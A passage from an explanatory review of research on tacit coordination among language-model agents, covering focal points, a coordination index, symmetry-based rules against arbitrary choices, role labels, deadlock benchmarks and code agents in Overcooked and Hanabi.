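Pairing A with 1 works as a focal point, Schelling's term for a choice that stands out to both players. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 models could find such points. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instructions ask the player either to pick any option, to guess a partner's pick, or to try to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

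The coordination index is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If nⱼ of the n answers are option j, then

CI = Σ over j of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index, which averages 1 for random answers. With five options, it reaches 5 if everyone agrees. These are the averages when the task was to match a partner:

| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models | Llama, told the place | Qwen, told the place |
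|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from one family agree more than a mixed group does. When Aharon and colleagues pooled different families, people did clearly better than the mixed group on the Nottingham questions that asked them to guess or match. Telling the models that both partners came from Nottingham raised the mixed group's agreement to the human level or above. This instruction also changed the stated partner from another language model to a person, so either change could have helped.

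Models and people sometimes choose differently when they have to guess a partner's choice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then took the first option on the list, although the order was random.

Agreement among models is therefore a poor predictor of agreement with people. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with human answers to the Nottingham matching questions lowered the normalised index by 0.87 compared with people alone. The drop was 0.49 with the instruction about the place.

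Aharon and colleagues use symmetry groups to explain when a focal point is unique. A group of relabellings sorts the possible solutions into orbits, and they assume that each player finds all members of an orbit equally salient. If exactly one orbit has a single member, that member is the focal point. For example, reversing the numbers 1 to 5 gives the orbits {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3}, so 3 is the focal point. Reversing 1 to 100 pairs every number with another, so no number has an orbit to itself. Swapping left and right puts the two driving conventions in one orbit, so neither stands out.

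If several solutions are each unique, symmetry alone can't determine which one to choose, so the players must also rank them in the same way. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, both a lever worth 1.01 points and a lever labelled "big red arrow" are unique. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

### Written rules against arbitrary choices

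Hayler and colleagues propose a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, instructing agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Developers would agree on it in advance and add it to every agent's instructions. This is nearly the opposite of telling agents where they are, which encourages them to use a shared culture.

Under the hand-written version, the agent should avoid an action if it uses a signal that an equivalent one could replace, or if it assigns roles that two interchangeable players could swap. This describes the idea of a symmetry-breaking policy in ordinary words, and the model has to find the symmetries itself.

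In cat-and-dog, the rules worked almost perfectly for text agents. With the rules, all 16 pairings of four models in the two roles scored exactly 5 over five games each, while averages without them ranged from −1 to 7. Showing the models examples of good play in three other games worked much less well.

The rules had mixed results across the nine games. When the same model played both seats, the failure rate fell in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2's average score also fell in six games, although three of those drops were small enough to be chance.

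Scores fell most in the ten-round signalling game. Grok's average dropped from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50, because both now took the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues count a score of 49.5 or less as a failure in this game, so these lower averages count as an improvement in reliability.

The players could have created a code in the first round. Alice sends either signal, Bob guesses, and the score shows both of them what the signal meant. The first guess averages 0 points and the other nine rounds earn 10 points each, so the expected total is 90. The written test rules out that first signal because the other one would have worked equally well. It is therefore stricter than equivariance, which allows a player to pick the signal at random and then keep to its meaning. An arbitrary choice does little harm if the partner can see its result and has time to learn from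 it.

Avoiding arbitrary roles can also leave everyone waiting. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the rules, Grok failed 30% of games, up from 14%, because each player waited for the other. Its average score still improved from −150 to −16, because the penalty is 1,000 points for a collapse but only 1 point for each turn of waiting.

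Code agents benefited less from the rules. In cat-and-dog, the rules raised the average score between programs written by different models from −0.51 to 4.46, but they helped little in most other games.

Hayler and colleagues also used a language model to search for better rules. The model repeatedly edited a text and kept versions that raised cross-play scores in cat-and-dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning text tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable "under several plausible partner interpretations". It worked better than the hand-written rules for Grok as a text agent and modestly improved play between programs written by different models. For models other than Grok, it did not improve play between separate programs written by the same model.

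### Instructions that assign the parts

Some tasks require agents to do different things, so they need a way to divide the work. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ten steps to take eight targets. The agents chose at the same time and couldn't exchange messages. Some targets required exactly one agent and others required both. The agents had different public labels, such as "Leader" and "Follower". The table gives the share of episodes in which they took every target:

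| Extra instructions | One agent per target | Both agents per target | Both kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about coordination | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Hand-written rules against arbitrary choices | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Use the labels to divide the work | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Randomness can't replace the labels. If two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick different ones at most ⅞ of the time. Finishing in the minimum of four steps therefore has a probability of at most

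⅞ · ⅚ · ¾ · ½ ≈ 0.27

The most successful instructions tell each agent to work out whether a target needs one agent or both and how to divide the work, then take the part that matches its label. For example, the Leader might take the first target on the list and the Follower the second. This is still a convention, since the reverse would work equally well. Copies of one model are likely to arrive at the same division, but Yuan and colleagues note that agents that reason differently may not.

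Caution is more useful when agents share a resource that they can exhaust. In a test with five agents, the resource lasted 59% of the planned time with the rules against arbitrary choices and 27% without them. With the instructions that use the labels, it lasted 85%.

*DPBench* (2026) also found that explicit instructions can prevent deadlocks. Its agents claim shared resources at the same time and can deadlock, each waiting for something another holds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, deadlocks disappeared when the instructions set a fixed order for claiming resources or told one agent to reverse its order. A single round of messages before the agents acted did not significantly reduce deadlocks, which still occurred in 86.7% of 30 games.

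### Newer models with time to test

Hayler and colleagues' code agents wrote each program in a single attempt. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models up to two hours to test and revise their programs. These models could run a program only with itself or with partners they had written, and they never saw programs from other runs.

In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where MATE scored 132 with unfamiliar partners, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 196. The comparison is uneven because MATE learned from images by trial and error, while Fable began with a written description and what it had already learned from text. In two other kitchens, where the cooks must form a convention during play, Fable's programs averaged 172 and 218 with one another. None of the four older training methods tested, including other-play, exceeded 23. Some of Fable's programs signal a convention, detect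 when the partner departs from it and try to establish a new one.

These results overturn the earlier pessimism about code agents, at least for the strongest models when they have time to revise their programs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well together, so success didn't depend on using one model for both partners. The models' training data may have included descriptions of these kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six, and its programs still beat all the older methods. Programs also coordinated well in two newly designed kitchens.

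The stated goal matters as well as ability. When Chirra and colleagues asked models for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger ones wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores, because they were better at exploiting private conventions.

In Hanabi, the researchers supplied the partner's conventions in writing. Will-Hanabi, a bot made by the game's community, follows the first level of the H-Group conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points with this bot without a description of these conventions and 20.25 with one. The bot scores 21.05 when it plays with itself. But the same description lowered Fable's average from 19.34 to 18.17 with partners modelled on human games, so a written convention appears to help most when it matches how the partner plays.

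Fable's programs were still weaker than trained networks at Hanabi, scoring about 21 with one another. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained a network by high-entropy self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the program's moves:

loss = (self-play loss) + 0.2 · (average of −log π(program's move | τ))

The network learned the written conventions from the program and the finer details of play from practice. Networks guided by Fable's programs averaged 21.69 when paired with Will-Hanabi, slightly more than that bot scores with itself, and 23.98 when paired with networks from other runs.
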